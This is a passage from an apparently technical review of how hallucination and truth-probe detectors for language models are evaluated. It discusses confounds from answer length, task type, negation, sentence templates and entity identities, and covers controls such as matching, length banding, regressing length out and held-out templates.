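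Length can also affect the labels. Many earlier evaluations used ROUGE, which scores an answer by its word overlap with a reference answer. In *The Illusion of Progress*, answers of more than 100 tokens consistently fell below the usual ROUGE threshold, whether or not they were right. A detector that responds to length then scores higher because it predicts the grader's mistakes. On one of the three datasets, eRank had an AUROC of 0.925 on Mistral's answers with ROUGE labels and 0.678 with labels from GPT-4o-mini. *Revisiting Uncertainty Quantification Evaluation in Language Models* (2025) shows analytically that a bias shared by the detector and the grader shifts AUROC systematically, so a larger test set would not remove the shift.

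### The correlation behind the RAGTruth results

Length can also mask another cue or be confused with one. *RAGTruth* (2024) is a collection of nearly 18,000 answers that language models wrote from supplied material, with human annotations of the hallucinated passages. In *Representation-based Broad Hallucination Detectors Fail to Generalize Out of Distribution*, Dubanowska, Żelaszczyk and colleagues (2025) found that the leading results on *RAGTruth* rest largely on a spurious correlation with the type of task rather than with length.

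RAGTruth has three tasks: answering questions from passages, summarising news, and describing a business from a structured record. Models hallucinate far more on the business descriptions. Dubanowska and colleagues wrote a rule that labels every business description a hallucination and every other answer free of hallucination. For Llama-2-7B, this rule had an AUROC of 0.712, compared with 0.733 and 0.746 for the two versions of ReDeEP, then the leading detector. ReDeEP combines measures of how much the model attends to the supplied material and how much it adds from memory.

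The AUROCs within each task show what was left after removing the correlation:

| Llama-2-7B | Business descriptions | Questions | Summaries | All together |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of answers with a hallucination | 86% | 52% | 46% | |
| Task rule | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.712 |
| ReDeEP (first version) | 0.395 | 0.636 | 0.577 | 0.732 |
| Azaria and Mitchell's probe | 0.548 | 0.570 | 0.596 | 0.749 |
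| Linear probe | 0.656 | 0.690 | 0.638 | 0.795 |

Each detector scores higher on the whole dataset than on any single task, because the whole dataset includes many comparisons between a hallucinated business description and a sound answer from another task. The linear probe keeps a modest signal within tasks, but the size of that signal is uncertain. In the paper's cross-task experiments, which used the layer that did best on the whole dataset, linear probes trained and tested on the same task scored only 0.556 to 0.601.

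A probe can easily use the task cue. The business records are in JSON, which is full of brackets and field names, and a linear probe on the last token's activation identified the prompts containing JSON with an AUROC of 1.0.

### Matching, banding and regressing

Matching means choosing items so that the true and false ones have the same lengths. A researcher can pair each false item with a true one of equal length and drop the rest. This requires no assumption about how length relates to truth, but the true and false items have to overlap in length. In HaluEval, many of the long hallucinated answers would have no match, and the result would apply only to the matched items.

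Length can reveal whether an item is true even when true and false items have the same average length. If every true item has 10 words, and half the false items have 5 words and half have 15, both averages are 10, but length still identifies every item as true or false. Baez and colleagues balanced the average length of their sycophancy conversations, which does not rule out a cue like this.

Matching lengths only in the test set shows how well a probe does without a length cue that it may have learned to use. If researchers also match lengths in the training set, training no longer rewards use of that cue.

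In banding, a researcher sorts all the items by length, divides them into groups and computes AUROC within each group. Agnimo, Korba and colleagues (2026) did this in *How Do Uncertainty Estimators Align with Hallucination Occurrence in LLMs?* with 1,959 RAGTruth answers from each of three models. For Llama 2 13B, the share of answers with a hallucination rose from 27% in the shortest fifth to 85% in the longest. The number of tokens had an AUROC of 0.75 on all the answers together, higher than any of the uncertainty scores in the study. Within the fifths, its average AUROC was only 0.54 to 0.57.

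This drop mostly follows from the method. Answers within a band have similar lengths, so length cannot separate them even if it is a real cause of error. An AUROC near 0.5 for length confirms that the bands are narrow enough to test other scores fairly. For Mistral 7B, the probability the model assigned to its own answer had an AUROC between 0.64 and 0.75 in all five bands, so length does not account for that score's success. For both Llama models, the same score was near or below chance.

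Banding assumes that the remaining variation in length within a band is too small to matter, and it needs enough right and wrong answers in each band. Agnimo and colleagues could not use it on a set of long encyclopedia-style answers, because 99.45% of Llama 2 13B's answers stopped at the 256-token limit. They also caution that the bands do not isolate a causal effect of length. On RAGTruth, the task may explain part of the trend, since it predicts hallucination so well. Banding answers by length within each task would test this.

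A detector can perform almost as well within length bands as it does overall. In *Actionable Hallucination Detection*, Vijayvargiya and Lokesh (2026) trained a language model add-on that flags when the model fills in a detail the user never gave, such as a flight date. The add-on is more elaborate than a linear probe and does not detect factual errors. Its AUROC was between 0.955 and 0.980 in every length quartile. It was 0.865 for the longest tenth, but that figure is very uncertain because it comes from only 31 examples.

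Regressing length out, also called residualising, uses every item without cutting the data into groups. A researcher fits a straight line that predicts the detector's score from length, then keeps only the difference between the actual score and the line. Here is an example with four answers, in which a higher score means that the answer is more likely to be wrong:

| Answer | Length | Score | Prediction from length | Difference |
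|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 10 | 1.1 | 1.0 | +0.1 |
| Correct | 20 | 1.9 | 2.0 | −0.1 |
| Wrong | 30 | 2.9 | 3.0 | −0.1 |
| Wrong | 40 | 4.1 | 4.0 | +0.1 |

The original scores rank both wrong answers above both correct ones, for an AUROC of 1. The differences have an AUROC of 0.5.

Althoubi (2026), in *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, found nearly as large a drop in real data. He counted hedging words such as "maybe", "wait" and "perhaps" in Qwen3-8B's answers to MATH-500, a set of 500 mathematics problems. Answers with fewer hedging words were more often correct, and the count predicted correctness with an AUROC of 0.807. After he regressed out length, the AUROC fell to 0.474. Longer answers have more room for hedging words, so the count seems to have measured little besides length.

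Dividing the hedge count by answer length gave a different result, lowering the AUROC from 0.815 to 0.611, which is still above chance. The two adjustments assume different relationships between hedge count and length. Division assumes that the count is proportional to length. If it isn't, the hedge rate still varies with length, and some of the remaining AUROC can come from length.

A straight line can also fit the effect of length poorly. In *HalluCXR*, the share of answers with a hallucination was 59% in the shortest fifth of answers, 35% in the second fifth, and 75%, 93% and 97% in the remaining three. The rate was high among the shortest answers partly because one model gave very short answers that were often wrong. If a score followed the same pattern, subtracting a fitted line would leave much of the length effect in the differences.

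### When length is evidence of error

Length sometimes carries real information about whether an answer is right, although all three controls treat it as a nuisance. Harder mathematics problems take more working, and models are more likely to get them wrong. Across Althoubi's eight models, length alone had an AUROC of 0.838 to 0.929 on MATH-500. He marked answers by exact match, so a grader's dislike of long answers cannot explain this. The range was 0.757 to 0.965 over all the open-ended mathematics sets and 0.521 to 0.798 on multiple-choice questions. *HalluCXR* shows a similar contrast, with an AUROC of 0.449 on narrow questions whose answers are all short.

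If a detector responds to the difficulty of the problem, and difficulty largely determines length, then regressing out length will remove most of the detector's signal. The four scores in the example could come from a detector that counts tokens or from one that responds to difficulty, and the adjusted AUROC would be 0.5 either way. A low AUROC after the adjustment therefore does not prove that the original detector used length.

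The distinction between detecting difficulty and detecting truth may not matter much for filtering out wrong answers, at least while the questions stay the same. Length does not carry over well to new questions. In all eight models, its AUROC was lower on Althoubi's four other benchmarks than on MATH-500, by between 0.079 and 0.220. The distinction is essential to any claim that a probe detects truth in the activations, because the probe could be detecting difficulty instead.

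The right control depends on the question:

| Question | Comparison that answers it |
|---|---|
| Does the detector find errors in answers like these? | Its score on the answers as they are |
| Does it improve on counting tokens? | Length alone against length and the detector together |
| Does it rank answers of similar length correctly? | Scores within length bands, or on a matched test set |
| Can a probe learn to find errors without a length cue? | Training and testing on matched items |
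| Does its score contain anything that a straight line in length cannot predict? | Its score after regressing length out |

*HalluCXR* compared a classifier that used length, confidence, question type and case type with one that used length alone. The first had an AUROC of 0.858, only slightly higher than the second's 0.843.

### Short templated statements

The figures above are all for model-generated answers. Statements such as "The city of X is in Y" leave much less room for a length cue, because their length depends only on the names. Marks and Tegmark balanced the countries across true and false statements, so a rule based on length should do little better than chance. Adding "not" makes a statement one word longer, but this helps a probe only if negated and affirmative statements are true at different rates.

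Without that balance, length might have partly predicted the label, because China and India have short names and many large cities, while Papua New Guinea has a long name and few large cities. Matching on length would not have removed the cue in the country names themselves, since "China" and "Nepal" both have five letters.

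## Sentence templates and negation

Templated statements about cities leave little room for cues of style or length, but when every statement has the same form, truth coincides exactly with certain other features. A probe can learn any of these features, and testing it on more statements of the same form will not show which one it has learned.

Negation is the standard example. Let *y* be +1 for a true statement and −1 for a false one, and let *p* be the statement's polarity (not the probe's output), +1 if it is affirmative and −1 if it is negated.

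| Statement | Truth *y* | Polarity *p* | Product *y*·*p* |
|---|---|---|---|
| The city of Paris is in France. | +1 | +1 | +1 |
| The city of Paris is in Australia. | −1 | +1 | −1 |
| The city of Paris is not in Australia. | +1 | −1 | −1 |
| The city of Paris is not in France. | −1 | −1 | +1 |

The product *y*·*p* is +1 whenever the statement would be true without the "not". For statements about cities, this means that the city is in the named country, which Marks and Tegmark call "close association". In the first two rows, *y* and *y*·*p* are identical, so a probe trained only on affirmative statements may learn either. In the last two rows they have opposite signs, so a probe that learned *y*·*p* gets every negated statement wrong.

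A probe can also learn a mixture, with a score of *a*·*y* + *b*·*y*·*p*. This score is (*a* + *b*)·*y* on affirmative statements and (*a* − *b*)·*y* on negated ones, so training only on affirmative statements constrains only the sum *a* + *b*. For example, a probe with *a* = 3 and *b* = 1 and a probe with *a* = 1 and *b* = 3 both give true affirmative statements a score of 4, but the first gives true negated statements a score of 2 and the second gives them −2.

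The same thing happens with anything else that a template holds constant. In statements of the form "*x* is larger than *y*", truth coincides with the first number being larger. In "*x* is smaller than *y*", this relationship is reversed, although neither template contains a negation. When Marks and Tegmark plotted activations for both kinds of statement, true and false ones separated in opposite directions in LLaMA-2-13B and in the same direction in the larger LLaMA-2-70B. In the smaller model, a probe would therefore probably give inverted answers on one template if it was trained on the other, even if it scored well on the template it was trained on.

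### The first clear test

Levinstein and Herrmann (2023), in *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, tested this on LLaMA 30B, a 60-layer model from Meta. They rebuilt Azaria and Mitchell's neural-network probe and, as in the original design, tested it on a topic absent from its training data. They then negated some of the statements about scientific facts and companies, so that "The earth orbits the sun" became "The earth doesn't orbit the sun". About half of the negated statements were true.

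In a second experiment, they made the task easier. They trained new probes on all the affirmative datasets, including the affirmative versions of the test statements, and added the negated statements from the other topic. The table gives the accuracy of both sets of probes:

| Layer | Facts | Negated facts, affirmative training | Negated facts, expanded training | Companies | Negated companies, affirmative training | Negated companies, expanded training |
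|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Last | 0.826 | 0.408 | 0.526 | 0.722 | 0.555 | 0.567 |
| Fourth from last | 0.821 | 0.373 | 0.568 | 0.766 | 0.460 | 0.629 |
| Eighth from last | 0.810 | 0.373 | 0.601 | 0.742 | 0.431 | 0.596 |

When the probes are trained on affirmative statements, five of the six accuracies on negated statements are below one half. Accuracies of 0.37 to 0.41 on the negated facts mean that the probes tended to rank false statements above true ones. A badly placed cut-off between "true" and "false" cannot explain accuracies below one half. If true and false statements are equally common, a probe that tends to give true statements higher scores has an accuracy of at least one half at any cut-off.

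But the inversion was incomplete. A probe that detected only *y*·*p*, and did so equally well on negated and affirmative statements, would have scored about 0.18 on the negated facts. A probe for "true and contains no negation", another candidate feature listed by Levinstein and Herrmann, would have classified every negated statement as false and scored about 0.5. The measured scores lie between these two values, so the probes may have learned a mixture of the two features.

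Levinstein and Herrmann concluded that the probes were probably finding some feature that correlates with truth in the training data, rather than a representation of truth. This is hard to dispute for the probes trained on affirmative statements, since their answers changed with the wording of a statement in a way that truth does not.

The second experiment is weaker support than it looks. The affirmative datasets contain about 16,000 statements, 10,000 of them about capitals, while the added set of negated statements about companies has 550. If the probes for negated facts trained on all of these, only about 3% of their training statements were negated. A probe that relied on *y*·*p* would have been right on most of the other 97%, so training would have done little to change it. Accuracies of 0.53 to 0.63 could also come from a probe that ranked true statements above false ones reasonably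 well but had a poor cut-off, for example because it gave all negated statements lower scores. AUROC would have distinguished poor ranking from a poor cut-off, but the negation results are accuracies.

LLaMA 30B may still have had a truth signal even though these probes failed. A language model may represent both *y* and *y*·*p*, and a probe trained almost entirely on data where the two agree could learn either one. Alternatively, the model may never have combined the fact with the negation at the layers tested, in which case no training data would have produced a good probe.

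Levinstein and Herrmann also tested contrast-consistent search (CCS), a method that uses no truth labels, which Burns and colleagues introduced in 2022. CCS trains a probe on pairs made up of a statement and its negation, so that the probabilities it gives the two members add up to 1 and are far apart. This rules out *y*·*p*, which has the same value for both members of a pair. But a probe can meet both conditions perfectly by tracking polarity, giving every affirmative statement 1 and every negated statement 0.

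The CCS probes mostly separated affirmative statements from negated ones. At the last layer, their average output was 0.968 for affirmative statements and 0.035 for negated ones, and their accuracy was 0.552. Levinstein and Herrmann had tried to hide the grammatical form by subtracting each group's average activation and dividing by its standard deviation. This step makes a linear probe's average scores for the two groups equal, so a linear probe would have had trouble telling them apart, but the reported probes were small neural networks. Pairing statements with their negations therefore removed one feature the probes could have learned instead of truth, but they could still learn grammatical form because they were trained without truth labels.

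### A general direction and a polarity-sensitive one

Bürger, Hamprecht and Nadler (2024), in *Truth is Universal*, replied that a well-generalising truth signal does exist, and that earlier probes missed it because it lies alongside a signal that depends on polarity. In their account, true and false statements separate within a two-dimensional part of the activation space. In the notation used here, the activation is roughly

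*h* ≈ *m* + *y*·*g* + *y*·*p*·*s*

where *m* is the average activation for the topic, *g* is the general truth direction and *s* is the polarity-sensitive one. Both *g* and *s* are lists of numbers of the same length as *h*. For affirmative statements the formula becomes *m* + *y*·(*g* + *s*), and for negated ones *m* + *y*·(*g* − *s*). Truth is linearly readable in both cases, but along different directions.

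The formula also predicts when a probe trained on affirmative statements will fail. Take the simplest probe, the average true activation minus the average false one. Trained on affirmative statements, it points along *g* + *s*. On negated statements, the true and false averages differ along *g* − *s*. Whether the probe ranks them correctly depends on the sign of

(*g* + *s*)·(*g* − *s*) = |*g*|² − |*s*|²

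If *g* is longer than *s*, the probe generalizes to negated statements. If the two are equally long, it performs at about chance, and if *s* is longer, its predictions are inverted.

Training on both kinds of statement solves the problem if the four cells of the truth-polarity table are equally common. The average of *y*·(*h* − *m*) is then *g*, because *y*·*y* is always 1 and the term with *s* is multiplied by *p*, which averages to zero. Multiplying by *y*·*p* instead of *y* gives *s* in the same way. The cells need to be balanced because polarity alone would help predict the label if negated statements were true more often than affirmative ones, as they are in TruthfulQA.

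Bürger and colleagues built a probe from this idea, called TTPD (Training of Truth and Polarity Direction). *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models* (2025) sets out a version of the procedure:

1. Subtract the average activation from every statement's activation.
2. Find a truth direction by least squares, using the labels *y* from affirmative and negated statements together.
3. Find a direction that predicts polarity *p*, by logistic regression.
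4. Reduce each activation to two numbers, its projections on the two directions.
5. Combine the two numbers into a probability with a weighted sum and the function σ.

The direction in step 3 predicts *p* itself, unlike *s*, which corresponds to *y*·*p*. Since the last step is a weighted sum, the polarity number can only raise or lower a statement's score by an amount that depends on how negated the statement appears. This in effect moves the cut-off for negated statements, which would correct the kind of misplaced cut-off that may have lowered accuracy in Levinstein and Herrmann's second experiment.

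The training data for this line of work cover six topics, including cities, chemical elements, inventors and Spanish–English translations. According to *When Truthful Representations Flip Under Deceptive Instructions?* (2025), each affirmative statement has a counterpart with "not" inserted, and further datasets join two statements with "and" or "or". Bürger and colleagues reported 94% accuracy on simple factual statements and found that the general direction carried over reasonably well to topics and sentence types absent from training. In their final figures, their linear classifier was 93.8 ± 1.5% accurate on 52 realistic scenarios in which the language model itself might lie.

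These results counter the claim that probes of this kind cannot handle negation, but they do not establish that *g* represents only truth. The calculation above separates *g* from features whose relation to truth reverses with negation, but not from features that agree with truth in all four cells, such as common belief. People who believe that Paris is in France also reject the statement that it is not, so common belief agrees with truth on both affirmative and negated statements. Marks and Tegmark acknowledge that they cannot separate the two using their simple, uncontroversial statements.

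### The balance shifts between layers

The lengths of *g* and *s* vary across a language model's layers. Poulis and colleagues measured how much of the truth-related variation in activations each direction explains at every layer of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. At layer 7, the polarity-sensitive direction explained about 38% and the general one about 9%. At layer 12, the layer that Bürger and colleagues had analysed, each explained about a third. By layer 16, the general direction explained more than the polarity-sensitive one, whose share was falling.

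If these shares roughly track the squared lengths of *s* and *g*, the formula explains why probes trained on affirmative cities statements gave inverted results on negated ones in early layers but not in the middle layers. Poulis and colleagues conclude that the two-dimensional picture describes a transitional stage in the model's processing. They describe the early probes as capturing sentence polarity, which is slightly imprecise. All affirmative statements have the same polarity, so polarity could not have separated the true ones from the false ones. The early probes must have used something closer to *y*·*p*.

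Marks and Tegmark saw the same progression in LLaMA-2-13B. In early layers, true and false statements about cities separated in one direction, and the negated statements separated in the opposite direction. In later layers the two directions were at right angles, as the formula gives when *g* and *s* are equally long, and later still they lined up. Marks and Tegmark suggest that the model first computes something like close association and only later a more abstract feature that correlates with truth in both datasets.

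### The probe or the language model

Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Probing the Geometry of Truth*, dispute Levinstein and Herrmann's diagnosis more directly. They argue that the inconsistency lies in the language model, and that simple probes find a consistent truth direction in models capable enough to have one. They trained four kinds of probe on affirmative statements and tested them on the negated versions, separately for each of the six topics. The number of topics on which the probes transferred rose with the capability of the model:

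| Language model | Topics with AUROC above 0.5, out of six |
|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B and its chat version | 0 |
| Llama-2-13B and its chat version | 4 |
| Llama-3.1-8B and its instruction-tuned version | 4 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 5 |
| Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct | 6 |

From Llama-2-13B-Chat onwards, the choice of probe made little difference, which supports the view that the language model matters more than the fitting method. However, an AUROC of only 0.51 counts as success, so a topic can pass even if *g* is barely longer than *s*, and a probe could pass on all six topics while still relying heavily on the polarity-sensitive signal.

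Bao and colleagues use the same facts in their training and test statements. Shared facts often make a test too easy, but they make this one harder, because a probe that had memorised which cities and countries go together would give inverted answers on the negated statements. An AUROC well above 0.5 therefore cannot come from memorised pairs alone.

As a control, they also ran probes on a copy of Llama-3.1-8B with random weights. These probes had AUROCs of 0.50 to 0.58 on statements about classes of animals, compared with 1.0 for probes on the trained model. The probes on the trained model therefore needed something it had learned, but that could be which animals belong to which class rather than truth, because this association is enough to classify affirmative statements.

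More recent evidence that the model matters comes from *Represented but misread* (2026), which compared language models before and after supervised fine-tuning, in which a model trains on examples of good responses. At each stage, a probe learned from simple statements and was then applied to negated geographic ones. The paper measures separation with *d*′, the distance between the average scores of true and false statements in standard deviations, with a negative sign if the false ones score higher. If the scores are bell-shaped and equally spread, *d*′ can be converted into an approximate AUROC:

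| Language model | *d*′ before fine-tuning | Approximate AUROC | *d*′ after fine-tuning | Approximate AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 2 7B | −1.28 | 0.18 | +0.69 | 0.69 |
| Apertus 1.5 8B | −1.43 | 0.16 | +3.05 | 0.98 |

Before fine-tuning, the direction that separated simple statements encoded whether the city and country belong together and ignored the "not". After fine-tuning, the same probing method gave the opposite sign, so the change must have come from the language model. Model size alone cannot explain the change, since the number of parameters stayed the same. The base versions of two other models, Qwen3 and OLMo 3, judged all the negated statements correctly when asked, so a model does not always need fine-tuning to handle them.

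These results don't establish what went wrong in LLaMA 30B. Levinstein and Herrmann used a neural-network probe on the last few layers of an older model, while Bao and colleagues used layers near the middle or earlier. But a probe's success on negated statements in one model is clearly weak evidence that probes will succeed in another, and even a new version of the same model needs its own test.

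The simplest remedy is to train on both statements and their opposites, which Marks and Tegmark found improved average accuracy on other datasets. For the cities statements, most of the gain came from negated translations, so it may partly reflect training on the word "not". The number statements are better evidence, because "larger than" and "smaller than" have little in common with the other datasets. In LLaMA-2-13B and 70B, probes trained on both kinds of number statement were over 95% accurate on Spanish–English translations.

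Bao and colleagues consider TTPD unnecessary in capable models, because the affirmative and general directions converge in those models. They also found that its outputs on Llama-3.1-8B resembled those of the difference-of-averages probe. The formula suggests that this is because the simpler probe already removes the polarity-sensitive part when the training set has equal numbers of statements in all four cells. The difference between the average true and false activations is then exactly 2*g*.

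### Likelihood as a rival to truth

Language models learn to predict text, so their activations can be expected to carry information about how probable a statement is. In affirmative statements, probable and true mostly go together. Marks and Tegmark measured the correlation between truth and the log probability that LLaMA-2-70B assigns to each statement:

| Dataset | Affirmative | Negated |
|---|---|---|
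| Cities | +0.85 | −0.63 |
| Spanish–English translations | +0.95 | −0.89 |

The sign changes because a language model tends to complete a negated sentence with the associated word. After "The city of Paris is not in", LLaMA-2-70B rates "France" as the most probable country, which would make the statement false. A probe that had learned likelihood would therefore do very well on affirmative translations and badly on negated ones.

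Truth probes trained on affirmative statements still often transferred well to the negated datasets in this model. This is good evidence that they don't mainly track likelihood. A high score from a probe trained on both affirmative and negated statements would be weaker evidence, because that probe could have learned from the labels that probable endings are false after "not".

Marks and Tegmark also trained probes on likelihood alone. They had LLaMA-13B generate ordinary text and ended each passage with either the most probable next token or the hundredth most probable. Probes trained to distinguish the two endings were accurate on affirmative translations but did worse than chance on other datasets, especially those where probability and truth are negatively correlated. So the models' activations contain information about truth beyond plausibility.

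The experiments on changing a model's behaviour are less decisive. Marks and Tegmark added a probe's direction to the activations of false statements and subtracted it from those of true ones, then measured how far the model's TRUE or FALSE verdict moved. On their scale, 0 means no effect and 1 means the model labels false statements TRUE as confidently as it does true ones, or the reverse. In LLaMA-2-13B, the difference-of-averages direction from affirmative and negated statements about cities scored 0.85 for making false statements seem true and 0.97 for the reverse. The direction learned from likely and unlikely text, which had no factual labels, still scored 0.70 and 0.54.

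The test statements were affirmative translations, where truth and likelihood have a correlation of 0.95. A direction that represents likelihood rather than truth could therefore shift the model's verdict. Repeating the intervention on negated translations would separate the two explanations. If the model uses likelihood for its verdict, moving a negated statement towards "probable" should make the model more inclined to call it false.

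Negation does not separate likelihood from *y*·*p*, because the relation of each to truth tends to reverse in negated statements. If a probe fails on these statements, the failure alone does not show whether it learned close association, probable wording or some combination. If it succeeds, it has passed a test that a probe relying on either one alone would fail.

### Holding out a template

Azaria and Mitchell held out topics because a probe that works on an unseen topic cannot be relying on facts about particular animals or companies. Levinstein and Herrmann's results show that this does not test whether a probe handles negation. Their first probes had seen neither the affirmative nor the negated scientific facts, but failed only on the negated ones. Adding more affirmative topics would not have exposed the problem, because *y* and *y*·*p* are identical in all of them.

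Holding out a template means keeping all statements of one sentence form out of training, even if the facts they express appear there in another form. This tests whether the probe gives the same answer when the wording changes but the facts do not. Many collections make this hard to do cleanly because each dataset has its own topic and template. When a probe is trained on "The city of X is in Y" and tested on "The Spanish word X means Y", both the topic and the template change, so either could explain a failure. Writing each topic in several templates allows a researcher to change one at a time.

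The new form also has to include cases where the rival features differ. "X is a city in Y" is a new template, but truth still coincides with close association, so a probe for *y*·*p* would pass. "The city of X is not in Y" changes the wording much less but is a much better test, because negation makes truth and close association differ. *The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026) arrives at the same requirement for probes that do not separate truth from a prescribed answer.

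Statements joined by "and" or "or" are an easier test than they seem. Bao and colleagues trained probes on single statements and found AUROCs above 0.5 on both kinds of compound for all six topics in Llama-3.1-8B, with lower scores for "or" on three of them. In the usual construction, each half of an "and" statement is true with probability 1/√2, or about 0.71, so that the whole is true half the time. A probe that perfectly classifies the second half and ignores the first would then have an AUROC of about 0.79. This is because the second half is always true in a true compound, but is also true in a false one with probability 0.71 × 0.29 / 0.5, or about 0.41. The probe therefore ranks a true compound above a false one 59% of the time and ties them 41% of the time.

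The same figure holds for "or", where each half is true with probability 0.29. A probe can therefore score 0.79 on compounds without combining the truth values of the two halves. Because both halves are affirmative, a probe that reads *y*·*p* for the second half would also score 0.79. Only a score clearly above 0.79 is evidence that the activation reflects the truth of the whole compound.

Poulis and colleagues tested probes on a stricter set of new sentence forms, all about cities and countries. Probes trained on simple statements did well on negated and "and" statements in suitable layers, but much worse on statements such as "Exactly 2 of the following cities are in Germany", followed by a list of five cities. Training on similar sentences with only two cities did not help much. A probe trained this way had an AUROC of nearly 1 on the two-city sentences but about 0.6 on the five-city ones.

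The shorter template also allows a shortcut. If the list contains two cities and the statement claims that exactly two are in Germany, a model can check that both cities are German without counting. This no longer works with a third city, and the scores fell as soon as one was added. The learned feature may have been "all the listed cities match", which coincides with truth only in the two-city template.

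Failure to transfer explains only part of the drop in AUROC from nearly 1 to 0.6. Even probes trained directly on the lists of five reached only about 0.75, so truth was harder to read from these activations in any case. A held-out-template score is therefore best compared with the score of a probe trained on the new template.

The text around a statement can affect the direction a probe learns, even when the statement itself is unchanged. Poulis and colleagues compared plain statements with the same statements inside a prompt that contains the question "Is the following correct?" and ends with "Answer:". The probe directions learned from the two versions had little similarity, although different wordings of the question gave similar directions. For simple affirmative and negated cities statements, probes trained on the plain version failed on the prompted one in only a few layers and then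 recovered. For arithmetic, the scores dropped sharply at the layers where truth first became readable in plain equations. Two quite different directions can classify the same statements correctly, so low similarity between directions is a poor substitute for testing transfer.

Without the question, probes trained on arithmetic had limited success on statements about cities. When both training and test prompts included it, the probes transferred almost perfectly to single, negated and "and" statements about cities, but still did not transfer to the counting tasks.

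The position of the false statement is another part of the template. Ichmoukhamedov and Martens (2025), in *Exploring the generalization of LLM truth directions on conversational formats*, found that probes transfer well between short conversations that end on a lie, but poorly to longer ones in which the lie comes earlier. A probe trained on the last token of these short conversations has only been trained to classify the final sentence. When more text follows the lie, the last token's activation may reflect that text instead. A test set in which every conversation ends on the statement being classified could not reveal this problem.

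## Entity identities as a shortcut

Even when true and false statements match in wording, length and polarity, the names in them can predict the label in three ways.

A statement's subject predicts its label if most statements about that subject are true, or most are false. Suppose a language model correctly answers 80% of the questions about half the scientists in a dataset and 20% of the questions about the other half. A probe trained to detect correct answers could learn each scientist's usual label. It would then be right on 80% of further questions about the same scientists, but it would have learned nothing that applies to new ones.

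An object predicts the label if it appears more often in true statements than in false ones. For example, "China" would predict the label in the cities dataset if the countries in its false statements were picked evenly from a list.

A fact can also appear in the training set and again, in different words, in the test set. For example, the training set may contain "Tripoli is a city in Libya" and the test set "Tripoli is the capital of Libya". A probe that has learned from the first statement's label to classify this pair of names as true can then classify the second statement correctly.

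Marks and Tegmark's cities dataset has one true and one false statement for each city, so the city alone doesn't predict the label. Under a random split, memorising cities would lower a probe's score. If 80% of the statements are used for training, the other statement about a test statement's city will be in the training set about 80% of the time, with the opposite label. A probe that stored only the label it had seen for each city would get all of those cases wrong and guess on the rest, for an accuracy of about 10%. Sharing entities between the training and test sets can therefore make a test harder as well as easier.

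A probe also cannot recognise a fact from the subject and the object separately. Suppose its score is one number for the city plus one for the country. "Paris is in France" and "Tokyo is in Japan" are true, and swapping the countries makes both false. The two true statements have the same total score as the two false ones, because each total includes both cities and both countries once. The probe therefore cannot rank both true statements above both false ones. To do that, it needs a feature of the combination, such as truth, close association, or some trace of that particular city-country pair that training has linked to a label.

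### A country that is more often the right answer

Azaria and Mitchell built most of their false statements by taking a value from another random row of the same table. If it matched the correct value, they drew again. These redraws leave a cue, because the most common values tend to appear less often in false statements than in true ones, though they are still frequent in both.

Suppose countries A, B and C hold 60%, 30% and 10% of the cities, and each city gets one true and one false statement. A false statement about a city in A can name only B or C, and it names B three times as often as C. These statements make up 60% of all false statements, with 45% naming B and 15% naming C. False statements about cities in B make up another 30%, with 25.7% naming A and 4.3% naming C. The remaining 10% are about cities in C, with 6.7% naming A and 3.3% naming B.

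| Country named | Share of true statements | Share of false statements |
|---|---|---|
| A | 60% | 32.4% |
| B | 30% | 48.3% |
| C | 10% | 19.3% |

A rule that labels a statement true only if it names country A is right on 60% of the true statements and 67.6% of the false ones. Its accuracy is 63.8%, even though it uses no information about the city. Ranking the statements by country, with A first and C last, gives an AUROC of about 0.64.

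For any set of countries, the share of false statements that name a country with share *p* of the cities is

*p* · (*S* − *p*/(1 − *p*))

where *S* is the sum of *p*/(1 − *p*) over all the countries. The larger *p* is, the more the formula subtracts, so the largest country is always underrepresented in the false statements. The cue is weak if no country dominates. With one country at 20% and eighty at 1% each, the best country-only rule has an accuracy of 51.9%.

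Marks and Tegmark's frequency-matched draw leaves the same cue. Once the correct country is excluded, this is equivalent to picking another city's country at random and redrawing if it is the correct one, so their cities dataset is only approximately balanced by country. The remaining cue is probably small, since Garg's text-only classifiers were near chance within most of Marks and Tegmark's datasets.

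### When one object covers more than half the subjects

A more careful choice of false countries can remove the cue completely if no country has more than half the cities. One way is to arrange the cities in a circle, with each country's cities next to each other, and use the country of the city halfway round in each city's false statement. Every country then appears equally often in true and false statements, and no city is paired with its own country in a false statement.

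If country A holds a share *s* of the cities and *s* is above one half, exact balance is impossible. A appears in a share *s* of the true statements, but in at most 1 − *s* of the false ones, because only cities outside A can have a false statement naming it. The rule "true if it names A" is therefore right on a share *s* of the true statements and at least a share *s* of the false ones, so its accuracy is at least *s* for any choice of false countries. In the example above, the best choice would only reduce accuracy from 63.8% to 60%.

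This limit applies to real data. Azaria and Mitchell's table of chemical elements has a column for standard state, and most elements are solids. If 80% of the elements in a dataset are solids, a rule that checks only for the word "solid" will correctly classify at least 80% of the statements about standard state.

One remedy is to drop solid elements until they make up no more than half of the dataset. Another is to write extra false statements about the liquids and gases, but then the subject predicts the label, because a statement about mercury is more likely to be false than one about iron.

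A third remedy is to use negation. *Toward a Graded Measure of Belief Stability in Large Language Models* (2026) puts each subject-object pair in both an affirmative and a negated statement, which have opposite labels. Each subject, object and pair therefore appears equally often with each label, even if 90% of the subjects are paired with the same object.

However, an entity's identity still predicts truth when combined with the statement's polarity. In the three-country example, country A is more common in true affirmative statements and in false negated ones, so a probe that reads both the country and the "not" could still be right 63.8% of the time. A probe that adds separate scores for the country and the "not" could not reach this accuracy, but a language model's activations may already contain the combination.

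### An early warning from Capitals and Cities

Holding out a topic keeps its facts out of training only if no other topic contains them. Levinstein and Herrmann had this problem with their probes on LLaMA 30B. They added Capitals, a dataset of 10,000 statements, to Azaria and Mitchell's six topics. The probes they tested on Capitals were trained on all six of those topics, including Cities.

Accuracy on Capitals was 0.967 to 0.973 in the three layers tested. No other topic exceeded 0.882, and most were between 0.69 and 0.83. Levinstein and Herrmann point out that Capitals overlaps substantially with Cities and that this explains some of the accuracy.

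The size of the effect of overlap is unknown, because they did not repeat the test without Cities in the training set. Capitals are also among the best-known cities, so the language model may represent facts about them more clearly. The second-best topic in every layer was Cities, whose probes were trained on all 10,000 Capitals statements. Overlap could explain this result, but so could geography being an easy subject.

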